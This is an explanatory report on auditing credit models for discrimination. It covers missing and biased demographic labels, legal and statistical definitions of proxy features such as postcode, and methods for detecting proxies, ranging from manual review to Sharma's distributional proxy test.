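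As a compromise, one lawyer's firm let its modellers run an automated bias estimator during development without seeing anyone's race or ethnicity. But it limited the number of runs, because a modeller who tried 150 versions could infer the demographic information. Suppose the estimated gap falls from 20 points to 12 when a modeller removes postcode. The modeller now knows that postcode is related to ethnicity, and enough of these experiments would reveal which combinations of features identify a group. The limit is a sensible protection, but it also restricts the search for a fairer model.

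Some firms have begun to let a single team finish its best-performing model and only then test it for disparate impact. This improves communication, but it relies on the team to keep the two stages separate.

### Refusals and inherited data

When a company does ask applicants for sensitive information, some will not answer. Applicants cannot check the promise that their answers won't affect the decision. People who have experienced discrimination have particular reason to doubt it, so the missing answers may well be concentrated in the groups that the audit most needs to examine.

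Other gaps date from before the project began. The lender trains its model on past loans, and the database that holds them was designed for collecting payments, not for comparing ethnic groups. A lender may also buy a credit score from a vendor. US fair lending law covers companies that provide credit to consumers but not vendors of credit scores, so the vendor may never have tested the score by group. In the EU, the GDPR limits the reuse of personal data for a new purpose, which can prevent a lender from using labels that another organisation holds.

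### What missing labels cost at each stage

Suppose the lender builds its model without ethnicity and obtains ethnicity labels a year later. At that point it can easily repair some of the damage, but some is permanent.

The project begins with framing, when the lender decides what to predict. If it knew which group each borrower belonged to, it could check whether a missed payment means the same thing in each group. Perhaps minority borrowers more often miss one payment and then catch up, so that counting a single missed payment as default would make them look riskier than they are. The lender can correct this later only if it has kept full payment histories, rather than just a yes/no record of default.

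Next, the team requests its data. Good privacy practice is to leave out names, full addresses and phone numbers, which the team does not need to model repayment. But an auditor may need these details to estimate ethnicity or contact applicants. The lender can therefore store them in a separate file, linked to the main table by a reference number. If the lender deletes that link, nobody can reliably attach a label to a row.

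A lender can most easily obtain consent when people apply. A year later, some have moved and others do not want to hear from a lender that turned them down. Some attributes also change. A person who reports a disability in 2027 may not have had it when the lender made its decision in 2026. The lender can ask about the earlier date, but the answers then depend on people's memories.

Labels also allow an auditor to sample small groups more heavily. A larger lender might draw a random sample of 1,000 from 50,000 applications for detailed review. A group that makes up 1% of applicants would contribute about 10 people. If 40% of them were approved, the margin of error would be roughly 30 percentage points either way. With labels, the lender could include 200 members of the group and reduce the margin to about 7 points. It can draw a new sample when the labels arrive, as long as it still has all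 50,000 records, but that sample will still leave out people who never managed to apply.

According to a former regulator whom Black and colleagues interviewed, lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Green variables are clearly connected with creditworthiness, yellow ones require more analysis, and red ones are not allowed. When choosing features, a lender can do some of this sorting by reading the column names, but it needs ethnicity labels to measure how strongly a yellow feature tracks ethnicity. Once it has the labels, it can run the tests and retrain the model. That helps future applicants, but not people the old model refused, unless the lender reopens their cases.

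Missing group labels do the least harm to the choice of measure. An auditor can calculate approval gaps later if the lender has kept its decisions, and can check calibration among borrowers if it has also kept the scores and outcomes. Missing labels even have a small advantage, because nobody can pick a measure because its results are flattering. But the auditor cannot find out later whether the refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender had known early that its refusals fell heavily on one group, it could have approved a few applicants just below the cut-off to see whether they repaid.

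### The bias in labels collected afterwards

Another problem with asking people after the decision is that those who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose the lender writes to all 1,000 applicants to ask their ethnicity, and 60% of those it approved reply, but only 20% of those it refused do.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 480 | 80 |
| Approved and replied | 288 | 48 |
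| Refused | 320 | 120 |
| Refused and replied | 64 | 24 |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 60% | 40% |
| Approval rate among those who replied | 82% | 67% |

The true gap is 20 points, but among people who replied it is 15. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.81, just above the 0.8 rule of thumb, so the lender would appear to pass even though both ethnic groups were equally willing to reply and everyone told the truth.

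In this case the auditor can correct the figures because the lender knows how many people it approved and refused. Counting each approved respondent as 1 ÷ 0.6 people and each refused respondent as 1 ÷ 0.2 gives the true rates of 60% and 40%.

The correction works only because ethnicity did not affect whether people replied. Now suppose that refused minority applicants are more distrustful and only 10% of them reply, which gives 12 replies instead of 24. The auditor then has 76 replies from the 440 refused applicants and counts each as 440 ÷ 76, or about 5.8 people. Even after this standard correction, the estimated approval rates are 56% for the majority and 54% for the minority, a gap of about 3 points before rounding, when the true gap is 20.

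The lender could not detect the error from the replies alone. The only clue is that the weighted figures imply about 150 minority applicants when there were really 200, which the lender would notice only if it had a reliable count from another source. A higher response rate would help only if it brought in the people who were reluctant to reply. Asking everyone before the decision is safer, because being refused a loan cannot then affect who answers. Some people will still decline to answer, and the auditor should report how many did.

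## What makes a feature a proxy for a sensitive attribute?

A lender that has never asked about ethnicity may still hold information about it in other columns, such as postcode. Researchers, regulators and courts define proxies differently, so two auditors can disagree about whether the same postcode column is a proxy.

### Four definitions

The broadest definition requires only a statistical association. A feature X is a proxy if knowing its value changes the probability that someone belongs to the group:

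P(A = minority | X = x) ≠ P(A = minority), for at least one value x

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, uses a similar definition. In *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024), it gives as examples of "proxy data" date of birth, which reveals a person's age, and postcode, which suggests a likely ethnicity. According to Kumar and colleagues, a US banking regulator has also described speaking mainly Spanish as a proxy for ethnicity. The drawback of this definition is that it covers nearly every column in a lender's table, since nearly all of them have some association with some group.

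A second definition also requires the feature to influence the model's output. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from the computer scientist Michael Tschantz, who separates proxy capacity from proxy use. Capacity is how well someone could recreate the sensitive attribute from the feature, and use is how much the feature drives the model's predictions. A photograph of a face has a high capacity to reveal skin colour, but a face-recognition system does not necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage. Similarly, a credit model might receive postcodes but give them no weight because income and debt predict repayment better.

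Under the US Federal Reserve's test, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through group membership, so that it stops predicting the outcome once everyone compared belongs to the same group. Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants live in two areas. North has 640 majority and 40 minority applicants, and South has 160 of each. The table shows two possible repayment patterns, both consistent with the earlier totals of 600 majority and 120 minority applicants who would repay.

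| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Minority share of applicants | 6% | 50% |
| Pattern 1: majority who would repay | 75% | 75% |
| Pattern 1: minority who would repay | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern 1: everyone who would repay | 74% | 68% |
| Pattern 2: majority who would repay | 78% | 65% |
| Pattern 2: minority who would repay | 75% | 56% |
| Pattern 2: everyone who would repay | 77% | 61% |

Area reveals equally much about ethnicity in both patterns, but under the Federal Reserve's test it is a proxy only in the first. There, area predicts repayment only because more minority applicants live in South. In the second pattern, area still predicts repayment within each ethnic group, perhaps because South has fewer stable jobs.

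Most real features are partial proxies. In the second pattern, the gap between the areas is 17 percentage points, but it falls to about 14 in a regression that controls for ethnicity. The other 3 points come from area standing in for ethnicity. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes such a feature as absorbing part of the group's effect. It suggests that a legal problem may arise when a feature's predictive power "stems primarily" from being a proxy, which is a looser standard than "only".

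Causal definitions ask how the association came about. Weerts and colleagues describe one by Kilbertus and colleagues, on which a proxy must be an effect of the sensitive attribute, and discrimination occurs if changing the proxy would change the prediction:

attribute → feature → decision

A proxy feature can affect a prediction indirectly, through other features. Suppose a hiring model gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. If studying computer science leads people to start programming earlier, then changing the degree subject would change the experience and therefore the prediction, so the model could still discriminate through degree subject.

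The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz use a narrower causal definition, closer to the Federal Reserve's, in which a proxy must predict the outcome because the sensitive attribute itself affects the outcome. If women drive more carefully and are also more likely to work part-time, an insurer that uses part-time work to predict claims is discriminating by proxy. Suppose instead that education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less religious. An employer that scores vocabulary may then disadvantage religious applicants, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call vocabulary a proxy, because its value to the employer comes from education.

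### Postcode, credit history and credit score

The table applies the definitions to three features, using Kilbertus and colleagues' version of the causal one.

| Definition | Postcode, for ethnicity | Length of credit history, for age | Credit score, for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Proxy where neighbourhoods are segregated | Proxy | Proxy |
| Association and influence | Proxy if it also moves the score | Proxy if the model relies on it | Proxy if the lender relies on it |
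| Federal Reserve's test | Proxy if it predicts nothing within an ethnic group | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |
| Causal path | Proxy if ethnicity affects where people can live | Proxy, since age limits it | Proxy if race has affected people's finances |

The Federal Reserve based its conclusions on its own data. It built a credit-scoring model and applied it to the records of 232,467 people, with demographic details mostly from the Social Security Administration. It then refitted the model in two "race-neutral" ways, first using only non-Hispanic white people, and then using everyone and controlling for race during fitting but leaving it out when calculating scores. If the features had been acting as proxies for race, the refitted models' scores should have differed from the original scores.

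On a scale from 0 to 100, the original model gave black people a mean score 28.3 points below that of non-Hispanic white people. Refitting the model raised black people's mean by only 0.1 point. So credit scores differ greatly by race but, on this test, are not a proxy for it.

Average account age, a measure of credit history, is strongly associated with a person's age. It was given more weight in the credit-scoring model when the Federal Reserve controlled for age, so it is informative even among people of the same age and is not a pure proxy. But the ordinary model absorbed some of the effect of age, which left people aged 62 or over with scores about 1.5 points lower than in an age-neutral model.

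Kumar and colleagues point out that the test relies on each feature having a clear weight, as in a linear model, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure a single feature's importance in a complex model. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that whether a feature is a proxy also depends on the outcome being predicted, so a column could be a proxy when predicting default but not when predicting fraud. The test also ignores how much the feature reveals about the sensitive attribute. A set of postcodes that sorted applicants perfectly by ethnicity would not count as a proxy if repayment varied between postcodes within each ethnic group.

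Causal definitions need assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm, because nobody can change an applicant's ethnicity and observe what follows. Some critics also argue that living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what race means in a society, rather than a separate effect of it. Defenders reply that an auditor who draws the causal paths must at least state their assumptions.

For an audit, it seems best to use association to decide which features to examine and influence to decide which matter most. The other two definitions help explain a disparity, but they are a poor reason to leave a feature unexamined.

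### Simple and complex proxies

A simple proxy is a single feature that reveals the sensitive attribute, while a complex proxy is a set of features that reveal it together. In the extreme case, no feature in the set reveals anything about the attribute on its own.

Suppose two brokers, Ash and Birch, each send the lender 500 applicants. Both offer a standard loan and an interest-free product designed for Muslim customers. Every Muslim applicant chooses the interest-free product, and nobody else does. Ash records the standard loan as code 1 and the interest-free product as code 2, but Birch reverses the codes.

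| | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 400 non-Muslim applicants | 100 Muslim applicants |
| Birch | 100 Muslim applicants | 400 non-Muslim applicants |

Muslims make up 20% of each broker's applicants and 20% of the applicants with each code. Knowing only the broker or only the code doesn't change the odds that an applicant is Muslim, but knowing both identifies every applicant's group. An auditor who checked each column separately would find no proxy. A decision tree could still pick out the Muslim applicants by splitting the data on one column and then the other.

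Weerts and colleagues give a more natural example, a boys' school that began to admit girls. Being over a certain age reveals little about a person's sex, and so does having attended the school once it has enough female graduates. But everyone who attended the school and is old enough to have left before the change is male.

Real data usually lies between these extremes, and many columns each reveal a little about the sensitive attribute. Kumar and colleagues cite Talia Gillis's finding that the variables in US mortgage data together predicted race better than ZIP code did. The Federal Reserve's model shows a similar cumulative effect. None of its 19 features had a correlation above 0.1 with race, partly because correlations tend to be low for small groups, yet the combined score differed by 28.3 points.

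Complex proxies are hard to avoid when the outcome differs between groups. If minority applicants repay less often, features that predict repayment well will usually help predict ethnicity too. Sharma accepts this and argues that lenders should manage complex proxies by measuring disparate impact.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

In EU and UK law, using a proxy can be either direct discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate treatment in the US, or indirect discrimination, which corresponds to disparate impact. A company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence and does not require intent. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against setting insurance premiums by sex, even though sex helps predict claims.

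Weerts and colleagues turn capacity and use into two legal tests for the clearest kind of direct discrimination by proxy. The capacity test requires an "inextricable link" between the feature and the protected characteristic. The use test requires that the feature significantly influence the decision and lead to less favourable treatment, though it need not be the main cause. The leading cases mostly concern the capacity test.

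| Case | Criterion | Characteristic | Inextricable link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (EU, 1990) | Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| *James v Eastleigh* (UK, 1990) | State pension age | Sex | Yes |
| *Maruko* (EU, 2008) | Marriage, where same-sex couples cannot marry | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| *Jyske Finans* (EU, 2017) | Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No |
| *WABE* (EU, 2021) | Ban on all visible religious or political signs at work | Religion or belief | No |
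| *WABE* (EU, 2021) | Ban on only large, conspicuous signs | Religion or belief | Potentially |

In *James*, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay, while women of the same age did not. UK courts call this "exact correspondence" because everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man, even though men aged 65 and over swam free.

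The EU court has been less strict. The ban on large signs in *WABE* also affects people who wear them for political reasons, but the court noted that certain religions require items such as headscarves. Courts in both systems often ask whether the person would have been treated better "but for" the characteristic. Weerts and colleagues conclude that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link, while indirect discrimination requires only a probabilistic one. *WABE* does not fit this conclusion neatly, and they acknowledge that the case law is inconsistent.

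A near-perfect correlation with a sensitive attribute may not be enough to make a feature a proxy for it. In the Adult income data, all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands are male, and "husband" is almost certainly inextricably linked to sex because the word refers to a man. All 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but that is a small sample, and the court said in *Jyske Finans* that nobody can presume that each country has only one ethnic origin.

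The use test excludes characteristics that are part of the background to a decision but not a reason for it. In the UK case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her but for her sex. The tribunal found that he dismissed her because their relationship had broken down.

On these tests, the lender's use of postcode would normally be at most indirect discrimination, since half of the applicants from South belong to the majority. The same applies to credit scores, because people of every race have low ones. Length of credit history is less clear. A 25-year-old could say that she would have a longer history but for her age. However, older people who have recently moved to the country also have short histories, so there is no exact correspondence between age and a short history. Whether the discrimination is direct or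 indirect matters less for age, because the UK Equality Act allows a lender to justify even direct age discrimination.

Weerts and colleagues intend their framework to flag possible discrimination. A model that passes both tests could still discriminate indirectly, or directly in some other way.

### Guidance from regulators in 2025 and 2026

The EHRC published its definition of proxy data in September 2024, in guidance for public authorities. Ali-Adib (2025), a lawyer at the EHRC, noted that the UK's data protection regulator and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had collaborated on the guidance.

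By 2026 the EHRC had also engaged with LinkedIn about tools that let employers choose who sees a job advert, and had made recommendations for platforms that offer them. According to *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, an event announcement from The ODI, a data non-profit, apparently neutral attributes such as current employer, education and group membership can be hidden proxies. They can steer women towards care or administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones without anyone intending it. The announcement calls this a risk of indirect discrimination, which fits the case law above.

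US credit regulation has moved in the opposite direction, since the CFPB's April 2026 rule covers only intentional proxies. Neither regulator has set a numerical threshold for how strong an association must be to make a feature a proxy. Sharma quotes a participant in Black and colleagues' interviews who complained that US regulators had still given lenders no metrics for identifying proxies.

### Features that are relevant but correlated

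The hardest cases are features that track a group and also help to predict repayment. Lenders argue that the link to risk justifies using these features. The Federal Reserve found that higher credit scores went with lower risk in every major demographic group. Lenders also say that scoring has expanded credit to minority applicants compared with other methods, a claim Kumar and colleagues consider credible. When they wrote in 2022, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores under disparate impact law. Ignoring risk can also hurt borrowers, since a loan they cannot repay leaves them worse off.

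Critics answer that the link to risk may itself result from discrimination. Rice and Swesnik (2014) argue that all five components of the widely used FICO credit score have a disparate impact, from payment history (35% of the score) to length of credit history (15%). They also dispute that existing scores predict risk adequately, and blame risky loan products and unsafe lending environments rather than borrowers. If lenders sold minority borrowers more expensive loans, for example, those borrowers would miss more payments, and their credit scores would fall as if the borrowers themselves were unreliable.

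The Federal Reserve's test cannot settle this disagreement, because it can show that missed payments predict default among white people too, but not why black people have more of them on record. In its model, payment history accounted for 7.7 of the 11 points of the racial gap that arose among people with similar types of credit record. Both sides could therefore be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the lender or the applicant should bear the consequences of past discrimination.

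Kumar and colleagues suggest asking what the feature is supposed to measure. Financial stability may differ between groups because of past discrimination, and some people would still accept it as a basis for lending. Trustworthiness should not differ between groups, so a gap is harder to justify in a feature that is supposed to predict repayment by measuring trustworthiness. This question matters more when lenders add new kinds of data. Upstart, the lending company that employs Sharma and funded the 2026 paper, drew objections from several US senators for using applicants' education in its model.

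Better evidence can sometimes narrow the dispute. Recent immigrants in the Federal Reserve's data had low scores because their US credit histories were short, but they repaid better than those scores predicted. Removing average account age from the model for people with clean records raised recent immigrants' mean score by 6.7 points. Removing length-of-history features from the whole model barely reduced accuracy. A standard measure of how well scores separate good borrowers from bad fell from 73.0 to 72.8. For recent immigrants, the feature's general link to risk is a weak justification for using it. The case against the feature is weaker for people under 30, whose scores also rose, because they had repaid slightly worse than their original scores predicted.

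## How do auditors find proxy features in a dataset?

Auditors usually start by reading the list of columns, then measure how closely each column tracks a sensitive attribute. This measurement requires group labels for at least a sample of people. We assume for now that the lender has them.

### Review by hand

A vendor told Black and colleagues that most US lenders start by having a person review the variables. The reviewer removes any column that records a protected characteristic and asks whether each remaining one is "intuitively related to credit worthiness". Many lenders record the answers in the green, yellow and red lists mentioned earlier. They examine yellow variables further, for instance by testing whether a variable is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", as one lawyer put it. Not every lender takes this further step. A lawyer at another firm saw little value in statistical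 tests of models whose inputs were ordinary credit data or standard application-form details.

*Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications* (Dodwell, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system for recording reviewers' judgements about proxy features at the telecoms company AT&T. Specialists in law, privacy and human resources would answer standard questions, including whether proxy features are a concern in their field and when the business may keep one. Each project would then have a "bias history" that records every decision to keep or drop a proxy feature, so that the next team does not have to start again. The paper gives an example but does not test whether the system helps reviewers find more proxies.

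The main weakness of manual review is that a column can be relevant to credit and still be associated with a group. Length of credit history, for example, belongs on any lender's green list but also tracks age. Reviewers also tend to judge a column as a whole, when a single value may reveal group membership. They may see "occupation" as harmless, although 94% of the people in private household service in the Adult income data are women. A reviewer also would not guess from the column names that "broker" and "product code" together identify every Muslim applicant in the earlier example of Ash and Birch.

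### Correlation, Cramér's V and mutual information

Correlation is the simplest screen for a numeric column. Write A = 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let p be the group's share of applicants:

r = (mean of X among members − mean of X among others) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ standard deviation of X

Under this formula, correlation can miss a proxy in two ways. First, it is zero whenever the two groups have the same mean, even if their values are distributed differently. If a large local employer recruited mainly from the minority and paid middling wages, minority applicants would cluster around the middle of the income range. Their average income could equal the majority's, so the correlation would be zero even though a middling income was strong evidence of ethnicity. Second, the factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5 for a group that makes up half the applicants but only 0.1 for a group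 that makes up 1%. The same difference in means therefore gives a much lower correlation for the smaller group. If a lender applied one cut-off to every group, the proxies it missed would mostly be those for small groups.

Cramér's V does a similar job for columns of categories. The auditor counts how many people fall into each combination of category and group (the observed count, O) and works out how many would do so if the two were unrelated (the expected count, E):

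χ² = sum of (O − E)² ÷ E over all combinations

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of people and k is the smaller of the number of categories and the number of groups. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For the lender's two areas, where the minority makes up 6% of applicants in North and 50% in South, V is 0.51. But V averages over everybody, so rare values hardly affect it. If all ten applicants from one apartment block belonged to the minority, a column recording whether someone lived there would have a V of only 0.20, even though it identified those ten people as minority members with certainty.

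Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the group:

I(X; A) = sum of P(x, a) × log[P(x, a) ÷ (P(x) × P(a))] over all values x and groups a

Unlike correlation, mutual information picks up relationships of any shape, such as one group's incomes clustering in the middle of the range, but it is harder to interpret. Weerts and colleagues used it on the Adult data and found that the best candidates were the relationship column as a proxy for sex, at 0.271, and country of birth as a proxy for race, at 0.094. They describe the measure as running from 0 to 1, but their counts give 0.271 only with natural logarithms and no rescaling. On that scale, a column that revealed everybody's sex would score 0.64. The relationship column therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex, which makes it a stronger proxy than 0.271 would suggest on a scale from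 0 to 1.

Even 43% is too low for some people, because mutual information is also an average. "Husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex almost perfectly, while "not in family" reveals little. Weerts and colleagues sensibly recommend looking at the table of counts behind any suspicious score, but this helps only if the score is high enough to attract suspicion.

Correlation, V and mutual information also assess one column at a time, so all three are exactly zero for both columns in the Ash and Birch example. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem, with a label such as a loan outcome in place of the sensitive attribute. If two yes/no features behave almost like coin tosses and the outcome is "yes" exactly when they differ, each feature alone gives almost no information about the outcome,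 but together they determine it. The paper calls this synergistic information and distinguishes it from information that only one feature provides and information that both provide.

Mutual information can capture synergy if the auditor calculates it for a set of columns jointly, but it is hard to know which set to test. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Testing every pair against six ethnic groups, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce about 57 false alarms in a table with no proxies. If an auditor has a particular combination in mind, Weerts and colleagues suggest building it as a new column. For example, school attended and year of graduation could become "attended when the school took only boys". Doing this for location data would require outside knowledge of which places are mosques, maternity clinics or women's toilets.

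### Predicting the sensitive attribute from the other columns

To search for combinations of columns that together act as a proxy, the auditor can instead train a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other columns, then test it on people who were not in the training data. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

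*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* uses this score to compare datasets. Its results for people-level tables, all from logistic regression, vary widely:

| Dataset | Attribute to predict | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Married or not | 0.99 |
| Adult income | Sex | 0.93 |
| German credit | Aged 25 or under | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.69 |
| Folktables (US census survey) | Race | 0.68 |

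Deleting the sex column from the Adult data would therefore do very little to hide a person's sex. The remaining columns in the COMPAS and Folktables data reveal less about race than Adult's do about sex, but they clearly still reveal something.

Only this one of the four screens can catch complex proxies that nobody has named in advance, because the classifier receives all the columns at once and can learn how they interact. But the classifier must be a type of model that learns interactions. A logistic regression doesn't, because it gives each column its own weight and adds up the results. On the Ash and Birch data it would set both weights to zero and score 0.5, and the lender would conclude that the data held no information about religion. A decision tree that split on broker and then on product code would score 1. A tree set to stop when a split brings no improvement would fail, because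 the first split brings none. Weerts and colleagues therefore advise testing with the same type of model that the lender uses for its decisions, so that the test can find any relationship the lender's model could exploit. By that standard, the AUCs in the table are minimum figures for a lender that uses anything more flexible than logistic regression.

The classifier produces one score, the AUC, for the whole table and does not identify the columns responsible, so the auditor has to remove or shuffle columns and see how far the score falls. The AUC is also an average over people. The apartment block reveals the ethnicity of ten of the 200 minority applicants, but a classifier that learned only this would score about 0.53.

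### Learning rules

Some auditors may prefer output that they can read. Gonçalves, Gouveia and colleagues, in *Proxy Attribute Discovery in Machine Learning Datasets via Inductive Logic Programming*, use a technique that searches a table for if–then rules, such as "if the relationship is husband, the sex is male". Their program turns each cell of the table into a logical fact. Where rows match in every column except the sensitive one, it keeps the majority answer. Because the search is slow, it works on a random sample of rows and then checks the rules it finds against the full table. It keeps a rule only if three figures are high enough:

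- Recall is the share of the group that the rule correctly picks out (at least 15% by default).
- Precision is the share of the people matching the rule who do belong to the group (at least 85%).
- Coverage is the number of people whom the rule correctly picks out, as a share of everyone in the table (at least 10%).

The researchers tried this on ten public datasets. At the loosest settings, the program found 83 proxy relations across eight of them. At the default settings it found 15, ten of them in the German credit data, and at the strictest it found seven. The researchers had listed 14 relations they expected from earlier work, and the program found most of these in at least one setting. None of its rules for the COMPAS and bank marketing data passed even the loosest thresholds.

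The rules can reveal patterns that other methods miss. In data on promotions at a US fire department, the program found that 94% of candidates with a combined exam score above 79 were white. An earlier study missed this because it divided the scores at 70. In the Adult data, a rule that combines two columns shows that 92% of people who were born in the US and have a bachelor's degree are white.

That second rule is weak evidence of a proxy, because 85.5% of people in the Adult data are white and a rule that labelled everyone white would also pass the 85% precision threshold. The coverage threshold, by contrast, excludes small groups. A rule cannot correctly pick out more people than the group contains, so no rule for a group that makes up less than 10% of the table can reach 10% coverage. Black people make up 9.6% of the Adult data, so at its default settings the program could not have reported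 a proxy for being Black, even if a column had directly recorded who was Black.

### The distributional proxy test

Sharma's paper addresses both problems, rare values and unequal group sizes. Its distributional proxy test takes one feature and one group at a time:

1. Find the group's share of all the people in the data, π.
2. Split the feature into regions. For categories, each value is a region. For numbers, the auditor can sort people by the feature and cut them into equal parts, such as tenths.
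3. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region.
4. Take the largest of these shares.
5. Choose how strong the evidence of membership must be, B, and calculate the threshold: T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ).
6. Flag the feature as a proxy if the largest share is at least T.

B is a Bayes factor, the proportion of group members who fall in a region divided by the proportion of everyone else who does. In the lender's data, 80% of minority applicants live in South but only 20% of majority applicants do, so living in South is evidence of minority membership with a B of 4. Multiplying the overall odds of membership by B gives the odds within the region. The minority's overall odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 gives odds of 1, which matches the minority's 50% share of applicants in South.

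Sharma fixes the strength of evidence, B, and lets the percentage threshold, T, vary with the group's share of the population. A fixed percentage would require much stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones. Suppose an auditor flagged any region in which 95% of people belonged to one group, which means odds of 95 to 5, or 19. For a group that is half the population, the evidence would need a strength of 19. For a group that is 3% of the population, whose starting odds are 3 to 97, it would need a strength of 19 × 97 ÷ 3, or about 614.

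| Group's share of everyone | Strength needed to reach a fixed 95% | Threshold T when B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

In step 2, narrow regions can reveal small clusters but also produce more false alarms. For example, a region with one person in it always belongs entirely to some group. Taking the largest share makes this worse, because it tends to select a region whose share is high by chance. Sharma recommends comparing T with a cautious lower estimate of each share, which is further below the actual share when the region has fewer people.

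### How well the test works

To compare the test with older measures, Sharma generated tables of 10,000 records with a group of 20% and planted proxies of known strength, γ. One feature rose smoothly with the chance of membership. Another had a "local pocket", a single tenth of its range where members were concentrated. The third was a yes/no column with a rare "yes", held by 1% of people. These are the average results at γ = 19:

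| Measure | Smooth rise | Local pocket | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share in any region | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Correlation | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Cramér's V | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Mutual information | 0.204 | 0.098 | 0.009 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The test's statistic is similar for all three, but the correlation is close to zero for the local pocket. A lender that screened its columns by correlation alone would miss that feature.

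The advantage over the other measures is smaller than Sharma suggests. Cramér's V reaches 0.50 for the local pocket, about as high as for the lender's two areas, so an auditor who used it would have noticed the pocket. The AUC in the table comes from ranking people by the raw feature, whereas a classifier that learned where the pocket was would have an AUC of about 0.70. The rare value is the more convincing case, since even a trained classifier would have an AUC of only about 0.52.

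The test's own threshold is 0.83 for a group of 20% when B = 19, and none of the three averages reaches it either. The figures match the cautious lower estimates, so the test will usually miss a proxy whose true strength is exactly at the limit. At γ = 40, all three averages were above the threshold.

On the Adult data, with B = 19, the test flagged 16 values in three columns. "Husband" was a proxy for being male, and "wife" and private household service were proxies for being female. The rest were countries of birth: Jamaica and Haiti for Black people, nine places including the Philippines, China and India for Asian and Pacific Islander people, and the Dominican Republic and Ecuador for people whose race was recorded as "Other".

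This list is more useful to an auditor than a single score for country of birth. It also avoids a quirk of mutual information. Being Asian has higher mutual information with being born in the US (0.035) than with being born in the Philippines (0.019), even though only 1% of people born in the US are Asian, compared with 95% of those born in the Philippines. US birth scores higher because it is very common and makes being Asian less likely.

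When B is fixed, smaller groups have lower thresholds. The "Other" group is 0.8% of the data, so its threshold was 14%, and the test flagged the Dominican Republic although only 20% of the people born there were in that group. A model that treated Dominicans badly would therefore mostly harm people outside the "Other" group. Sharma also left out values with fewer than 30 people, which removed Laos and Cambodia even though both passed the threshold. This is a reasonable guard against chance, but it can exclude the smallest communities here too.

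The test's largest gap is that it checks only one feature at a time. In the Ash and Birch data, every broker and every product code has the same 20% share of Muslims, so the strength of the evidence is exactly 1 and the test flags nothing. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still reveal the group when combined, so an auditor who uses it still needs the classifier. The test also measures only proxy capacity, so a flag does not show that the lender's model uses the feature.

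The choice of B is a judgement. Living in South, with a strength of 4, is not a proxy at B = 19 but is one at B = 3. Sharma used B = 3 in a second example, on Californian census data, where the lowest level of education only just counted as a proxy for "some other race" (a cautious estimate of 29% against a threshold of 28%). At B = 19 the threshold would have been 72%. To help choose B, Sharma suggests looking at the strength of features that lenders already agree are acceptable, such as credit scores. Two values of B would then divide features into low, medium and high risk, much like the coloured lists. This risks being circular, because a threshold set just above the strength of the features in use will never flag any of them.

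That choice also has commercial consequences, because a lender with a high B can keep more of its features. The second half of the paper describes how to alter flagged features instead of dropping them. Upstart, Sharma's employer and funder, has patents pending on some of the paper's methods. This commercial interest doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and anyone can check the results on the Adult data, but outsiders have not yet tested the method on a real lender's table. An auditor should set B before seeing which features it would flag.

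### When the group labels are estimates

Outside mortgages, a US lender is more likely to have a BISG probability for each applicant than a recorded race. The test can use these by adding up the probabilities in each region instead of counting people, but the estimates blur the result. Sharma gives the example of a group that is half the population, with an estimator that assigns every member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. In a region where 95% of people are members, the estimated share is:

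0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The true share just meets the 95% threshold for B = 19, but the estimated share is well short of it, so the test would miss the proxy.

The lender can correct for this by using the same calculation to lower the threshold. Suppose its estimates average 0.6 for minority applicants and 0.1 for majority applicants. A region at the true threshold of 83% would then have an estimated share of about 51%, so 51% becomes the new threshold. The adjustment is smaller when the estimates are more accurate. To find the two averages, the lender needs a sample of people whose ethnicity it knows.

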